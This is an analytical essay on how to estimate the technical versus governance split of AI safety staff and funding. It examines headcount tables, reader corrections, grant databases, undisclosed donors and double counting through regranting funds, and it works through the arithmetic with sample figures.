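| Center for AI Safety | 5 | 5 |

These divisions are McAleese's guesses. He told one reader that, for the non-technical organisations, he had guessed what fraction of the staff focused on AI safety. Both tables list Epoch AI under forecasting, so they don't show why 5 of its people are counted as technical and 20 as non-technical.

Guesses about how to classify staff at even a few organisations can noticeably change the overall split. The AI Security Institute, Epoch AI and the Center for AI Safety together have 110 FTEs, an estimated 60 of them technical. Counting all 110 as technical would raise the technical share of the whole count from 54.7% to 59.2%, and counting them all as governance would lower it to 49.3%. Dividing each organisation's staff between the two categories, even roughly, is probably better than either.

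Listing an organisation twice is correct only if the two rows cover different people, or different parts of the same people's time. The Center for AI Safety's two rows of five FTEs each would be correct if they represent five researchers and five advocates, or ten people who each split their time equally between research and advocacy. If both rows count the same five people as full-time, the total is five FTEs too high.

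Some staff have been counted twice if an organisation's two rows add up to more than its number of relevant staff. Suppose the AI Security Institute had only 50 relevant people, including the 25 in the non-technical table. Removing those 25 from the non-technical row would raise the technical share to 56.0%. If they do governance work, however, they should be removed from the technical row instead, which would lower the share to 53.7%. Correcting the share therefore requires knowing what these people do as well as how many were counted twice.

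The Machine Intelligence Research Institute also has two rows, but its technical row of 10 FTEs ends in 2024, when its advocacy row of 5 begins. McAleese leaves closed rows out of his active total, so he counts the institute only once in 2025.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* originally listed Apart Research's technical staff twice, at 10 and 40 FTEs. A reader asked whether one row might be the core team and the other volunteers at its hackathons, but McAleese said the duplicate was a mistake. A single row of 30 FTEs replaced the two. This removed 20 FTEs, but his technical total fell by only 16 because the total first printed was four lower than the sum of its rows. Adding up the rows again before reusing a published headcount would catch this kind of error.

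Duplicates are harder to spot when one person has several affiliations. In the comments on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, a reader looked at five people listed by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. One had already been counted at another Cambridge centre, and a second did not seem to work on safety. McAleese found 21 senior and other research fellows on the Leverhulme Centre's pages, noted that many of them also worked elsewhere, and thought 5 was a good conservative estimate. Finding such duplicates requires a list of people, because comparing organisations' names would not reveal them.

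### Corrections from readers

The Leverhulme Centre was listed at 25 FTEs in 2025. One reader thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to advanced AI, and expected similar overcounting at other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. McAleese agreed that he might have overestimated in some cases and offered to lower the Centre's figure.

On the technical side, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said the 10 FTEs listed for it were a major undercount and estimated 18. Not everyone on the Center's website works on AI safety, so the website was an imperfect guide too. In 2022 McAleese had found 40 people there, but 21 were graduate students and 11 were interns. The Center's total therefore depends on who does the counting and whether they include students. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had at least 40 people, rather than the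 30 listed.

The next table applies these corrections to the revised totals, taking 40 for Google DeepMind and 6 for the Leverhulme Centre.

| Correction | Technical | Non-technical | Technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 604 | 500 | 54.7% |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, 10 to 18 | 612 | 500 | 55.0% |
| Google DeepMind, 30 to 40 | 614 | 500 | 55.1% |
| Leverhulme Centre, 25 to 6 | 604 | 481 | 55.7% |
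| All three | 622 | 481 | 56.4% |

All three raise the technical share, but they are a poor sample of the errors in the count because they concern organisations whose staff or acquaintances happened to read the post and comment. Adding the policy teams that the count omits at some frontier AI companies would lower the technical share.

### Academics outside AI safety organisations

The researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected more broadly that McAleese had counted people who work at AI safety organisations, which the researcher thought significantly underestimates the number who work on AI safety. Much of this work happens at places that don't call themselves AI safety organisations. The researcher could attest to this for technical work in universities and expected the same of other sectors. The count also includes some employees of listed organisations who do other work,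 but the researcher expected the undercount to be larger.

McAleese agreed, and said he was using staff at AI safety organisations as a proxy for the size of the field. He said his count would leave out, for example, someone researching language models who splits their time between general benchmarking and new alignment methods, and that he might add an "other" category. The researcher replied that the count also misses people who work on safety more or less full time without using the label, and suggested looking at Chinese research institutes and at "responsible AI" initiatives in the United States.

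Counting people by the share of their time spent on each kind of work would solve only part of this. An estimator can count a benchmarking researcher as 0.4 of a person only after finding that researcher, and a search that goes organisation by organisation misses most university departments. The gap may also change over time. In a comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, a 2024 forum question, McAleese suspected that safety work in academia had grown faster than staff numbers at new organisations.

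The omission probably affects the technical side more. The first-hand testimony is about technical work, and research on robustness or interpretability overlaps with ordinary machine learning, so researchers can do it without calling it safety. McAleese's non-technical table also includes broad policy institutes such as the AI Now Institute, while his technical table includes few equally broad computer science groups. University groups account for roughly 130 of his 604 technical FTEs, and university centres for about 50 of the non-technical ones. If he missed as many university FTEs as he counted on each side, the technical share would rise from 54.7% to about 57%.

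It is reasonable to guess that the true correction to the technical share is upward, but nobody has counted the missing people, and some evidence points the other way. One reader pointed to a very large social science literature on AI governance. McAleese found more than 300 researchers with the "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar in 2025, up from 45 in 2022. That is about six times the staff of the university centres in his non-technical table. The tag doesn't show how much of their time goes to governance or whether they work on safety, and some of them must work at organisations he already lists. But if he missed 200 academic FTEs and only 40% of them were technical, the technical share would fall to 52.5%.

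### Today's staff in past years

McAleese's 2025 model uses each organisation's present size for every year since its founding, so it includes 30 technical safety staff at Google DeepMind in 2010. A reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people in the whole field doing what they would have called research on existential risk from AI, while the model gives about 50 for that year. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high.

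McAleese's 2022 model assumed that each organisation started with one FTE and grew linearly. For an organisation founded in 2015 that has 10 people today, that model would count 1 person in the first year, while the present model would count 10. McAleese noted that linear growth is also a flawed assumption, because some organisations grow quickly and then level off.

The choice affects the split as well as the total, because the organisations in the two tables have different founding dates. The next table applies both rules to the organisations in his 2025 tables, using the printed figure of 489 non-technical FTEs. For organisations that have closed, the straight-line figures assume growth until the year they closed.

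| Year | Constant size: technical, non-technical | Share | Straight-line growth: technical, non-technical | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 154, 227 | 40.4% | 80, 92 | 46.5% |
| 2022 | 386, 294 | 56.8% | 158, 158 | 50.0% |
| 2025 | 604, 489 | 55.3% | 604, 489 | 55.3% |

If organisations are assumed to stay the same size, the technical share jumps by 16 points between 2020 and 2022 and then slips. The jump comes largely from organisations founded in 2021 and 2022, which are counted at full size from the start. Anthropic alone adds 40 technical FTEs in 2021, its founding year. If organisations are instead assumed to grow in a straight line, the technical share rises steadily. In McAleese's own rounded headcounts, it falls from 75% in 2022 to 55% in 2025.

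The total depends even more on the choice of rule. Between 2020 and 2025, the field grows by a factor of about 2.9 under the constant-size rule and about 6.4 under the straight-line rule. Both rules also miss organisations that closed before anyone compiled the list. Measuring a trend requires a headcount from each year, made with the same definitions, or at least archived staff pages, rather than a single present-day count.

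### Evidence on people who cross over

No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked AI safety staff how they divide their hours between technical and governance work. Several sources come close, and the nearest is a study of job advertisements.

Weronika Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) analysed the skill tags on AI safety and security jobs that 80,000 Hours advertised between March 2023 and March 2026. The most common combination was research with policy, in 414 postings, or 11.3%. This isn't a reliable measure of how many jobs combine technical and governance work, because policy analysts do research too. In universities, 46 of the 51 policy postings also had the research tag, compared with 66 of 212 in public institutions, which suggests that the combination often means policy research.

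Combining policy with software engineering or information security would be a clearer sign of a mixed job. Neither pairing is among the eight common combinations that Zurek lists, the rarest of which had 104 postings, so each probably accounts for less than 3%. The true overlap could be larger, because jobs are tagged only with their most important skills and many are never posted on the board.

The postings also allow a rough check on McAleese's division of the AI Security Institute, which advertised 215 of the jobs. Of these, 84 had the policy tag, and 27 of those also had the research tag. Counting the 27 as half policy puts the policy share at about 33%, the same as McAleese's 25 out of 75. Some of this agreement is luck, because the other postings include operations and management jobs, and advertisements show whom an employer wants to hire rather than who works there.

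Changes in the tags over time are less useful. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) reports more demand for policy skills after mid-2023, when the organisation decided to put AI governance and policy at the top of its career rankings. The article also says that 80,000 Hours has surely made some mistakes in choosing and categorising roles.

Many applicants to MATS, a research fellowship, are interested in more than one kind of work. For the summer 2026 cohort, MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* (2026) counts 445 applicants to the policy and strategy track, 373 to technical governance and 584 different people across the two, so 234 people, more than half of the policy applicants, chose both. These figures need some caution because the introduction gives only about 250 applicants for technical governance. Across all five tracks, the totals in MATS's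 *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) add up to 3,465, but only 2,203 people applied, so adding the tracks together would overstate the number of applicants by 57%.

The overlap between governance and mainstream technical research is much less certain. The largest track, for empirical research, had 1,683 applicants. At least 64 of them must also have chosen a governance track, since the two groups add up to more than the total number of applicants, and as many as 584 could have. Choosing both on an application form also doesn't mean that someone does both kinds of work.

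Evidence on moves between the two sides is thinner. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* used LinkedIn profiles to trace 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships. The strongest links were within each side. Thirteen people went directly between MATS and SPAR, both mainly technical, and 13 between the governance fellowship GovAI and ERA, which the analysis also classes as governance. Links between the two sides were weaker, with 6 people moving between MATS and ERA and 4 between MATS and Talos, a policy fellowship. The profiles cover an estimated third to a half of all alumni, and people tend to leave junior programmes off LinkedIn. A move between MATS and a governance fellowship may not be a change of subject, because MATS also has governance fellows.

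Surveys of alumni could fill this gap, but in the 2025 survey that MATS (2026) describes, the 123 respondents reported their type of employer, not their type of work. Someone who left an interpretability project to advise ministers would appear only as a government employee. Participation was also voluntary, and the most engaged alumni were the most likely to respond.

Mixed roles may become more common. In 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS found growing demand for people who can turn technical work into action in governance and policy. Few of the interviews were about governance jobs, and none produced a count of mixed roles. For now, the 11.3% of postings that combine research and policy can serve as a cautious upper estimate of the share of staff who do both. If that estimate is about right, counting staff by main role instead of by time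 can change the technical share by at most 6 percentage points.

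## Reading grant databases and allowing for undisclosed donors

An estimator can apply a sorting rule only to the grants they can see, and every public list leaves some out. Coefficient Giving is the field's largest funder, so the gaps in its list matter most.

### From approval to publication

A database row contains little information about a grant. Open Philanthropy listed "London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)" with the recipient, amount ($1,647,005), date and focus area (capacity building). Most grants made before mid-2025 also have a page that briefly summarises the grantee's work. Coefficient Giving produced these pages only from 2012 to mid-2025, according to its *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, so anyone sorting newer grants has to rely even more on titles.

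Grants appear in a funder's database some time after the funder approves them. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* describes the older procedure, in which communications staff drafted a description, the grant's investigator approved it and the grantee sometimes checked it. Some grantees asked for a delay until they had put out a press release or built a website, and a backlog sometimes slowed publication. Coefficient Giving now says entries typically appear within a few months of the grant.

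The total for a given year therefore keeps growing after the year ends. If a funder awards grants evenly through the year and there is a three-month delay, someone who downloads the database on 31 December misses a quarter of the money. This does not change the technical share if technical and governance grants are equally late. But if technical grants are concentrated towards the end of the year, as they may be when a programme is growing fast, an early download understates the technical share. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the funder's technical safety giving more than tripled between 2024 and 2025.

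One entry can also cover several grants. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* combines two grants from May 2024, worth $2,381,609 together. Grouping doesn't change the total amount of money, but it makes a count of grants too low. The entry lists AI Safety Support as the recipient, so searching the recipient column for MATS would miss it. In 2023, Open Philanthropy stopped naming the recipients of most grants to individuals but kept listing the amount and focus area. An estimator can still add up these grants, but can't look up what each person works on.

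### Whether the withheld grants are for governance

Coefficient Giving says it publishes the vast majority of its grants. In rare cases it withholds one because publication could put the grantee's safety or privacy at risk or make the work much less effective, especially in a sensitive political or legal setting. Its older rules gave the example of grantees working on contentious political issues, whose opponents could use the information to prepare.

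The database may leave out more governance money than technical money, since a campaign for an AI bill is more likely to have opponents than a proof about neural networks, but the rules don't establish this. They apply to everything Coefficient Giving funds, including farm animal welfare and global health, so the withheld political grants may have little to do with AI. The older rules also mention grantees in countries whose governments have targeted people running charitable projects, and a technical researcher could live in one. Some technical projects may also be sensitive, such as research on how someone could steal a model's weights.

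If the inference is right, its effect depends on how much money is missing. The table applies the omission formula to a database in which 60% of the published money goes to technical work.

| Withheld fraction of the money | All of it governance | Two thirds governance | Same mix as published grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57.0% | 58.7% | 60.0% |
| 10% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 60.0% |
| 20% | 48.0% | 54.7% | 60.0% |

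"Vast majority" suggests the first row, where the error is at most three points. However, the phrase describes the number of grants, not their value. If a funder publishes 95 grants averaging $1 million and withholds five averaging $5 million, it has disclosed 95% of its grants but only 79% of the money it granted.

The best evidence would be a total for withheld grants in each programme. The Transformative AI Fund, which is replacing the Long-Term Future Fund, plans to leave sensitive grants out of its database but include them in aggregate reports broken down by cause area. Coefficient Giving has reported a 2025 total of $157 million for technical safety, which can be compared with the technical grants in its database. The same comparison for governance would test the inference directly.

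Another test is to compare a funder's database with its recipients' accounts. Suppose ten governance groups report receiving $50 million from a funder whose database shows $42 million, while ten technical groups report $80 million and the database shows $76 million. The database would be missing 16% of the governance money and 5% of the technical money, and the technical share would be 61.5% instead of the 64.4% calculated from the database. This difference would support the inference if it lasted beyond the usual publication delay. US private foundations also have to list the grants they pay in their annual tax returns, so a grant missing from a database may still appear there.

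The published technical share is probably slightly too high because some funding is undisclosed, but any estimate of how much to correct it is a guess.

### Several totals for one funder

Published figures for Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2024 range from $28 million to $168 million. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, the October 2024 count described earlier, gives the lowest figure, and Coefficient Giving's September 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives the highest. Open Philanthropy's review of 2024 and the CEO's later letter give two figures in between. The table adds three figures for 2025, the last from Manifund's bulletin of funders' annual totals.

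| Year | Amount | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28 million | *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* | Public non-policy grants in one focus area, by late October |
| 2024 | $46 million | Coefficient Giving's letter | Technical safety |
| 2024 | About $50 million | Open Philanthropy's review | Technical safety research projects |
| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving's September 2026 post | Technical safety, security and field-building |
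| 2025 | $157 million | Coefficient Giving's letter | Technical safety |
| 2025 | $351 million | Coefficient Giving's September 2026 post | Technical safety, security and field-building |
| 2025 | About $400 million | Manifund's bulletin | Public grants from two funds |

All four figures for 2024 could be correct. The October count was two months short of a full year and missed grants that were not yet public. One grant probably explains much of the difference. Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting* reproduces a database entry, dated June 2024, for $12 million that FAR.AI was to pass on as grants for technical safety research. The October count can't have included it among the technical grants outside evaluations, because those came to only about $9 million. Either the entry appeared after October or the analyst filed the grant under another heading. Adding it brings the count to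 $40 million, within $6 million of the letter's figure, and lowers the share that went to evaluations from 68% to 48%.

The $168 million figure is larger than the $46 million figure mostly because it covers more kinds of work. It includes security and field-building, which the October count mostly left out because it used a single focus area. The MATS grants, for instance, were labeled capacity building. If the technical part of the $168 million is the letter's $46 million, the other $122 million went to security, field-building and anything else the total covers.

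The post doesn't name governance in either total, which suggests that governance is excluded. But the post also gives a $68 million renewal for Epoch AI as an example of how the funder supports grantees' ambitions, and Open Philanthropy's review of 2024 mentioned Epoch AI as a grantee in its paragraph on the governance and policy team. The post doesn't say that grants to Epoch AI count towards its annual totals, so an estimator should treat the amount of governance money in the $351 million as unknown, not as zero.

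### Why the difference is not governance spending

It is tempting to subtract the $351 million from the bulletin's $400 million and call the remaining $49 million governance. Manifund's figure comes from the public grants of Coefficient Giving's Navigating Transformative AI Fund and its Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund. It leaves out non-public grants and may include some that are neither governance nor anything in the September post's total. Let D be the database total and R the total that the funder states for technical safety, security and field-building. Governance spending is then

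G = (D − R) + x + h − o,

where x is governance money already in R, h is money missing from the database and o is money in the database that belongs to neither category. The subtraction gives the right answer only if x, h and o happen to cancel out.

If x is zero, h is $10 million and o is $40 million, governance spending is $19 million. If x is $20 million, h is $50 million and o is $10 million, it is $109 million. With the letter's $157 million for technical safety, and with field-building and security left out, the technical share is 89% in the first case and 59% in the second, compared with 76% from the simple subtraction. These values of x, h and o are invented, but none is far-fetched for a funder of this size.

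The number of grants is another sign that the two 2025 figures don't cover the same set of grants. Manifund counted 226 public grants in the two funds. According to Coefficient Giving's letter, its technical team alone made more than 200, which would leave at most 25 for governance, field-building and everything else. The governance grants of over $1 million in 2025 already include those to the Centre for the Governance of AI, Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and the Center for a New American Security. Either some entries combine several technical grants or many grants are missing, and the missing grants would have to be fairly small for the public total to exceed $351 million.

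Money from other donors complicates the comparison further. In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy wrote that its database generally left out grants it advised for donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of its main funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Other donors accounted for about 15% of the funds it raised or directed that year. In 2025 they gave more than $200 million of the total, which was over $1 billion. Those figures cover all causes, and much of the money was for lead poisoning and global health, so they can't be used to estimate how much AI funding the database leaves out. Coefficient Giving has since moved to a separate database for each fund, which may include more of this money.

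### Grants that last several years

A multi-year grant recorded under a single date can make a funder's priorities appear to change when they have not. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a grant of $11,955,246 over five years, all dated January 2021. Suppose the funder also makes $10 million of technical and $10 million of governance grants every year from 2021 to 2025, each lasting one year. Counting grants by date would then show a higher technical share in 2021 than in later years, even though the Center's grant covers all five.

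| Method | Technical share in 2021 | Technical share in each year from 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole grant in the first year | 68.7% | 50.0% |
| Grant spread over five years | 55.3% | 55.3% |

In the first row, the funder seems to lose interest in technical work after 2021, although the Center has the same income every year. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites this grant as an example of why Open Philanthropy's annual totals vary so much. Over the full five years, the technical share is 55.3% by either method, so averaging over several years is safer than relying on a single year.

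To spread a grant over several years, an estimator needs to know how long it lasts. This grant's summary gives its length as five years, but Coefficient Giving no longer writes such summaries, and titles often omit the length. Past entries can also change, so an estimator should keep a dated copy of the data. Good Ventures updated the amount of this grant in April 2024, more than three years after the award.

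Even the average over a long period can be wrong if the period cuts off grants of different lengths. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. If Redwood is technical and Epoch AI is governance, as McAleese mostly classifies it, the technical share of the two commitments is 51%. Per year of funding, the amounts are $35 million and $22.7 million, which makes the technical share 61%. The Next Web headline *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* gives a different figure for Redwood. The $36 million could be about half of the same support or a separate grant, and an estimator should find out which before adding it to the $70 million.

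### Anonymous gifts

In 2021 an anonymous donor gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) cryptocurrency that the institute sold for $15,592,829. According to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), the institute could spend at most $2.5 million of this each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5,592,829 became available in 2025.

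Knowing the donor's name would not help classify this gift, because whether the money counts as technical or governance depends on the recipient. The date matters more, because MIRI's focus changed. In 2021 it was a technical organisation, so counting the gift when it was committed would classify all of it as technical. But at least 36% of the gift became available only in 2025, after MIRI switched to advocacy (in 2024, according to McAleese's tables).

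Gifts to MIRI have continued on a similar scale. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, on top of $3.4 million from its December fundraiser, including $1.6 million in matching money. MIRI credits the $10 million to Moskovitz himself, not to Coefficient Giving, so a search of only Coefficient Giving's database might miss it. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* allowed for "probably at least $1m per year" from individual donors. MIRI's two large gifts in 2026 total nearly 13 times that amount.

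A single gift can also be larger than all the other funding in a count. The overview left out a cryptocurrency donation of $665 million that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021. If a field had $60 million of technical funding and $40 million of governance funding, counting the whole donation as governance in that year would lower the technical share from 60% to 8%. Counting only what the Institute spends each year avoids this, as well as the need to value a cryptocurrency before anyone has sold it.

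### Advised giving and donor-advised funds

Knowing a donor's name doesn't help much if nobody publishes the recipients. Longview Philanthropy's *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future* says that Longview offers grant recommendations to donors who give over $1 million a year, and that these donors can either pay the recipients directly or contribute to one of its funds. Direct payments don't pass through Longview, so they won't appear among its own grants.

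According to Manifund's bulletin, Longview directed over $60 million in 2025. In Kindora, a directory of charities' grants, the largest 2025 grant from Longview's US charity is $219,000. Both figures can be correct if most of the money went straight from donors to recipients or through other entities. Longview also works on nuclear weapons and biological threats, so the $60 million may not all be for AI.

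Even Longview's pooled giving is only partly public. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* describes a private fund that raised $20 million and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025. The money supported research, engineering, field-building, communications and advocacy, but the page doesn't list the amount for each. Longview offers the full report to prospective donors of more than $100,000.

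Suppose a count finds $400 million in funding, 60% of it technical, but misses Longview's $60 million. Including that money would make the technical share 52% if it all went to governance and 65% if it all went to technical work. The Frontier AI Fund's mix of grants makes either extreme unlikely. If a third of the $60 million were technical, the share would be 56.5%.

A donor gives money to a donor-advised fund, an account managed by a charity, and later recommends grants from it. The charity's public records show where the money went but not whose account it came from. Kindora's list of 2025 grants from Founders Pledge, which manages such funds, includes $1,096,000 to the Center for AI Safety, $726,000 to Palisade Research and $584,000 to MATS. An estimator can classify these by recipient without knowing the donors. The $1 million to the RAND Corporation is harder to classify because RAND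 works on many subjects and the stated purpose, "fund charitable activities", is the same as for the others.

Donor-advised funds also add a delay. Money can sit in an account for years between the donor's contribution and the grant, so counting contributions gives earlier dates than counting grants. Counting both would include the same money twice.

### Political groups and AI company employees

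Some US advocacy groups are organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, which lets them lobby more freely than ordinary charities and take some part in election campaigns. They don't have to name their donors publicly. Political action committees do report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but when a donor is a 501(c)(4) group, the original source stays hidden. Grant databases that focus on charities will miss much of this money. Since little of it pays for technical research, leaving it out overstates technical research's share of funding.

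Counting all political spending on AI would overstate the governance side of AI safety, because the total would include money spent opposing safety rules. Open Philanthropy's review of 2024 described the emergence of a well-organised lobby against AI safety regulation. An estimator therefore has to sort groups by what they advocate before adding up their budgets. Political donations by AI companies should be counted separately, as company spending.

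The Federal Election Commission publishes the donor's name and employer for contributions above $200 in an election cycle, so one can search for donations by staff of Anthropic or OpenAI. The results would include gifts to candidates for reasons unrelated to AI and miss any gifts to 501(c)(4) groups.

Most of the 2026 evidence on charitable giving by these employees is about future giving. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) interviewed Alexander Berger, who expects new AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. As The Next Web notes, this depends on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. The forecast covers giving to all causes, by investors and founders as well as employees. In its September post, Coefficient Giving is more cautious, writing that it is unclear how much will arrive and when.

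Still, 1% of $40 billion is $400 million, about as much as Manifund counted for Coefficient Giving in 2025. If that money arrived and no database recorded it, a count of $400 million would miss half of the combined total. With a published technical share of 60%, the true share would be 70% if the undisclosed donors gave 80% to technical work and 40% if they gave 20%. There is little basis for choosing either figure, because people who build models for a living might prefer technical research but might also think their employers need stricter rules.

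### Using accounts and tax filings as a check

Recipients' tax returns can help estimate how much undisclosed donors gave. Most US charities file a public tax return, Form 990, which gives total contributions, total spending and the cost of the main programmes. Public copies normally leave out the names of large donors. If a policy group's return shows $10 million of contributions and grant databases account for $6 million, the other $4 million came from donors that the databases missed. An estimator can add that $4 million to the governance total without identifying the donors. The same method works for 501(c)(4) groups, which file the same form.

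For a single year, spending is usually a better measure than contributions. Under normal accounting rules, a charity that receives an unconditional promise of money over five years records roughly the whole amount as income when the donor makes the promise. Its spending shows when it used the money. However, adding up spending across organisations can count grants twice, because the same money appears in the budgets of both the grantmaker and the recipient.

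A charity whose financial year ends in December can, with an extension, file its 2025 tax return as late as November 2026. Funding announcements come out sooner but are less precise. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists five principal supporters, including Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Fund, but not how much each committed. Readers can still compare the total with the funders' databases. If the entries for those five add up to much less than $30 million, some grants have not been entered yet, were withheld from the databases, or came from other funders.

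Other organisations have no useful return of their own. The Center for Human-Compatible AI is part of a university, whose accounts cover thousands of other activities. Some projects operate under the legal status of a host charity, which files one return covering all of them. One such host, Ashgro, received $741,500 in the Founders Pledge grants. Companies that are not charities don't file Form 990, and organisations outside the United States follow other rules.

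These gaps probably affect the technical side more, because more of its staff work at universities. Leaving all university groups out of McAleese's 2025 count would lower the technical share of staff from 54.7% to 51.3%. An estimate based on tax returns could therefore include advocacy groups' undisclosed money but still miss university laboratories, which would make its technical share too low.

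## Removing money counted twice across regranting funds

Missing grants make a total too small, but adding funders' databases together can make it too large, because a grant in one funder's list may pay for grants in another's. This happens mainly through regranting funds, which receive money from other funders and pass it on as their own grants.

### One dollar in several databases

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) has made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026). EA Funds runs LTFF and several other funds, and describes Open Philanthropy as its largest institutional donor (*Institutional Funding*). Open Philanthropy once recommended two grants totalling $5,026,513 to EA Funds. Part was for operating costs, and the rest was for regranting through LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports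 community projects.

Suppose Open Philanthropy gives EA Funds a dollar for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), and LTFF grants it to an interpretability researcher at a non-profit. Open Philanthropy's database lists the dollar under capacity building, with EA Funds as the recipient. LTFF's database lists it as a technical grant, and the non-profit's accounts list it as income. An estimator who adds up all three sources counts three dollars. Searching Open Philanthropy's recipients for "Long-Term Future Fund" might not find the first entry.

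LTFF is now closing, which adds another step. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) explains how the fund's managers will spend its last $3.7 million. About $0.9 million will seed the Transformative AI Fund, whose launch announcement mentions a seed grant of about $1 million, presumably the same money. The other $2.8 million is for existing applicants and similar projects, and most of it will go through Lightcone Commons, a platform where several funders share the cost of grants.

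Oliver Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) lists the tentative backers of the platform's first round. Jaan Tallinn plans to give $10 million, Dustin Moskovitz about $5 million, and two anonymous donors at least $5 million between them. LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund plan to give about $2 million each, and two individuals about $0.3 million together. The total is at least $24.3 million, of which about $4 million comes from funds that raise money from other donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a round of recommendations made for Tallinn, so his giving also appears under that fund's name. Separate rows for Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons may therefore count the same money more than once.

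Funders on Lightcone Commons who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. In Habryka's example, one funder would give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, so they share the first $100,000 and the keener funder pays the remaining $50,000. If the keener funder has a budget of $5 million and the other has $10 million, the keener funder pays $83,333 in total and the other pays $66,667. Both can truthfully say that they backed a $150,000 project, but adding the project's full cost once for each funder gives $300,000.

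The platform also lets selected people make grants between rounds. If one of them gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 allocated to that project in the next round reimburses the grantor's budget. Adding a list of early grants to a list of round allocations could therefore give a total of $20,000 for a project that received $10,000.

A similar overlap affects the bulletin of funders' annual totals behind the $400 million figure for Coefficient Giving. It has separate rows for Manifund and for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), a multi-donor fund that makes some of its grants through Manifund. For 2025, it lists $6 million for Manifund and about $10 million for AISTOF, the latter based on $30 million raised over three years rather than on grants made. The bulletin says that money may repeat between rows but should have little effect on the overall picture. That is fair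 for the 2025 total of about $554 million, which would be only about 1% too high even if all of Manifund's money repeated another row. But in a count of just AISTOF, Manifund, LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which total $54 million, the same duplicate would make the total 12.5% too high.

### Counting at the donor or at the recipient

An estimator can count each dollar once by choosing one end of the chain and using it throughout.

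Counting at the original donor means including the donor's grants to regranting funds and adding only the money those funds received from donors not yet in the count. For example, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* reports that in 2022 LTFF got about 40% of its funding from Open Philanthropy, about 50% from direct donations and the rest from other institutions. A count that already covers Open Philanthropy and the other institutions should add only the direct donations. The proportion changes from year to year. In 2023 Open Philanthropy agreed to give LTFF two dollars for every dollar it raised from others, up to $3.5 million, so Open Philanthropy provided two thirds of the combined total of matched donations and matching funds.

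Counting money at the donor shows how much the field depends on each donor, but not what the money paid for. Open Philanthropy's "capacity building" label doesn't show how LTFF divided its grants between technical and governance work. This method also counts the regrantor's running costs and any money it hasn't spent, such as the $3.7 million LTFF had left when it announced its closure.

Counting money at the final recipient means leaving out transfers between funders and keeping only the grants to people and organisations that do the work. This makes the grants easier to classify but doesn't show who paid for them. It also leaves out the regranting funds' running costs. Lightcone Commons charges up to 5% on top of its grants, so $20 million of grants could cost its backers $21 million.

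Counting grants at the final recipient misses any that regrantors have not reported. By 2026 LTFF had not published a payout report for a long time, and the Transformative AI Fund has promised quarterly reports but not yet produced one. If a regrantor publishes nothing, deleting the transfer to it removes the money from the count, so it is better to keep the transfer and mark it as unclassified.

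For estimating the technical share, counting at the recipient is usually the better choice, since the share depends on what the money was for.

### A transfer of 10 units

Suppose a donor gives 60 units to technical work, 30 to governance and 10 to a regrantor. The regrantor raises another 10 from other donors and spends 15 on technical work and 5 on governance.

Counting at the recipient gives 60 + 15 = 75 for technical work and 30 + 5 = 35 for governance, so the total is 110 and the technical share is 68.2%. Counting at the donor gives the same total (100 from the first donor and 10 from the others), but 20 of these units have no category until the estimator looks up the regrantor's grants.

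If the estimator adds both databases together and classifies the transfer as technical, the total is 120 and the technical share is 70.8%. Double counting makes the total 9.1% too high, but the share less than 3 percentage points too high.

The shift depends on how the estimator files the transfer and how many times the money changes hands.

| Treatment | Technical | Governance | Total | Technical share |
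|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct count | 75 | 35 | 110 | 68.2% |
| Transfer added as technical | 85 | 35 | 120 | 70.8% |
| Transfer added as governance | 75 | 45 | 120 | 62.5% |
| Transfer added as field-building | 75 | 35 | 120 | 68.2% |
| Two transfers added as governance | 75 | 55 | 130 | 57.7% |

In the fourth row, the share is correct because it leaves field-building out, but the total includes 10 units of field-building that never happened. In the last row, the 10 units pass through a second regrantor before reaching the people who do the work.

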